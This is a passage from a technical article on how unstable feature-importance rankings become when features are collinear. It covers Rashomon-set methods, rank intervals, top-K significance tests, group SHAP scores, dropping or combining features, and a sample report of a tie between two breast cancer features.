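where e is the tolerated increase in mean squared error. With e = 0.02, the coefficients must differ by 0.2 when ρ = 0, by 0.63 when ρ = 0.9 and by 2 when ρ = 0.99.

The analyst still has to choose the tolerance. A larger tolerance includes more models and leaves fewer pairs of features ranked, until there is nothing left to report. Laberge and colleagues suggest plotting the share of possible statements that remain at each tolerance and choosing a tolerance just below the point where that share drops sharply. In their house-price example, they first dropped one feature from each pair with a rank correlation above 0.55, because they expected correlated features to increase the disagreement. The example therefore doesn't show how much of a ranking would remain with collinear features.

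The set of good models also changes with the data. Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023), in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, drew 500 bootstrap samples from a dataset of 124 observations and found that the number of good models ranged from ten to over 10,000. In one sample, the importance of one feature ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 across the good models, so some of them did not depend on it. In another sample, it ranged from 0.33 to 0.36, which makes the feature look essential.

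Their solution is to average over the bootstrap samples. For each sample, they find all the good models and calculate the share in which a feature's importance is at most k. Averaging that share across samples for every value of k gives the feature's full distribution of importance. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) describes the results as much more stable than earlier calculations. The main practical obstacle is finding every good model. In 2023, Donnelly and colleagues knew of code that could do this for only one nonlinear class, decision trees.

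To find how often the order of two features reverses, the analyst has to keep the two scores from each model together and look at their difference, because the separate distributions of the scores don't contain this information. Suppose half the models give the features scores of 1 and 0, and the other half give 0 and 1. The order reverses in half the models. If instead half the models give 1 and 1 and the rest give 0 and 0, every model ties the features, yet each feature has the same distribution as before.

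Rank intervals are another way to show uncertainty, and they can show overlapping ties that a single list can't. *Confident Feature Ranking* (2023) draws on statistical work on confidence intervals for ranks. A simple version bounds a feature's rank by counting the features that score significantly higher and those that score significantly lower. In the earlier example with A, B and C, only A and C differ significantly, so A's rank is 1–2, B's is 1–3 and C's is 2–3.

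Someone who needs only the top few features can test just those. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) gives a procedure that estimates the scores from an initial set of samples and tests whether the top K features are correct with a chosen probability. If a comparison fails, the procedure takes more samples of the features involved and repeats the comparison. It stops when every necessary comparison passes, or returns "Failed to verify" if it reaches its sampling limit first.

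The scope of such a guarantee depends on what counts as a sample. Drawing more samples in the SHAP calculation for one model can establish that model's top features, but testing whether a refit would have the same ones requires a new fit for each sample. If two tied features fell on either side of the cutoff, the test would then usually fail to verify the top features, which is the correct result.

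### Scoring a group

The earlier least-squares example showed that data can determine the total effect of two collinear features much more precisely than each feature's share of it. A score for the pair can therefore be stable even when the features' individual scores are not.

The group score should come from the group's combined contribution to each prediction. Adding up the members' mean absolute scores can give a different answer:

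| Coefficients | Sum of the members' scores | Score of the combined contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 and 0.3 | 1.60 | 1.59 |
| 2.3 and −0.3 | 2.07 | 1.60 |

The two models make nearly the same predictions, but the sum of the members' scores is 30% higher in the second model because the scores use absolute values, so contributions that partly cancel are added together. Adding the members' signed SHAP values for each row before taking absolute values avoids this.

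An analyst can't tell from a group score which member matters, and the score depends on where the analyst draws the group's boundary. Caraker and colleagues suggest grouping features with correlations above 0.5 and describing the members as interchangeable. Their grouping of the breast cancer data put 25 of the 30 features in one group, so that group's score would show little more than that the tumour measurements matter. Correlated features also aren't always interchangeable. Mean area and mean concave points, for example, kept a steady order. Groups with similar scores can still swap places, as individual features can.

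### Dropping or combining features

An analyst can also remove collinearity before training, commonly by dropping features whose variance inflation factor exceeds some limit. The factor is 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of a feature's variance that the other features explain. For two features with correlation ρ, it is 5.3 at ρ = 0.9 and 50 at ρ = 0.99.

Dropping one of two correlated features changes the model as well as the explanation. If Y = X1 + X2 plus noise of variance 1, dropping X2 raises the lowest possible mean squared error by 1 − ρ². That is 0.02 at ρ = 0.99, which hardly matters, but 0.19 at ρ = 0.9. Nearly all the importance is also assigned to X1, and a reader who doesn't know X2 was dropped may think X1 is uniquely important. If the analyst keeps whichever feature predicts better in the sample, a new sample may reverse the choice. The choice is stable if it is based on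 something that doesn't depend on the sample, such as which feature is cheaper to measure.

Replacing the two features with their average loses less accuracy. If their true effects differ by d, the lowest possible error rises by (1 − ρ)d²/2, which is zero for equal effects and 0.0005 for d = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9. Principal component analysis replaces correlated features with uncorrelated combinations of them. For two standardized features, these combinations are proportional to their sum and difference. With tumour radius and perimeter, the sum measures size and the difference roughly measures how irregular the outline is, so both have a clear meaning. Combinations of 30 features are usually much harder to interpret, and Caraker and colleagues object to the method because it destroys the features' original meaning.

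### Reporting a tie

Caraker and colleagues offer a template that lists the correlated features, gives an estimated flip rate and attributes the instability to training seeds. A useful report also needs to specify what changed between fits, how many fits there were and what rule defined a tie. If the report explains a deployed model's decision, it should also include that model's own scores.

For the two breast cancer features that swap most often, a report could read:

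Worst perimeter and worst area, which have a correlation of 0.98, are tied in importance. We fitted 50 XGBoost models, each with a new seed and a new random split of the same 569 cases, and the two features' average importance scores (mean absolute SHAP) were 0.94 and 0.90. The gap of 0.04 has a standard error of about 0.04, and we call any pair with a gap below two standard errors a tie. One order appeared in 26 models and the reverse in 24, so two such models rank the features differently about half the time. These models don't show which feature matters more, and data from new patients could favour either.
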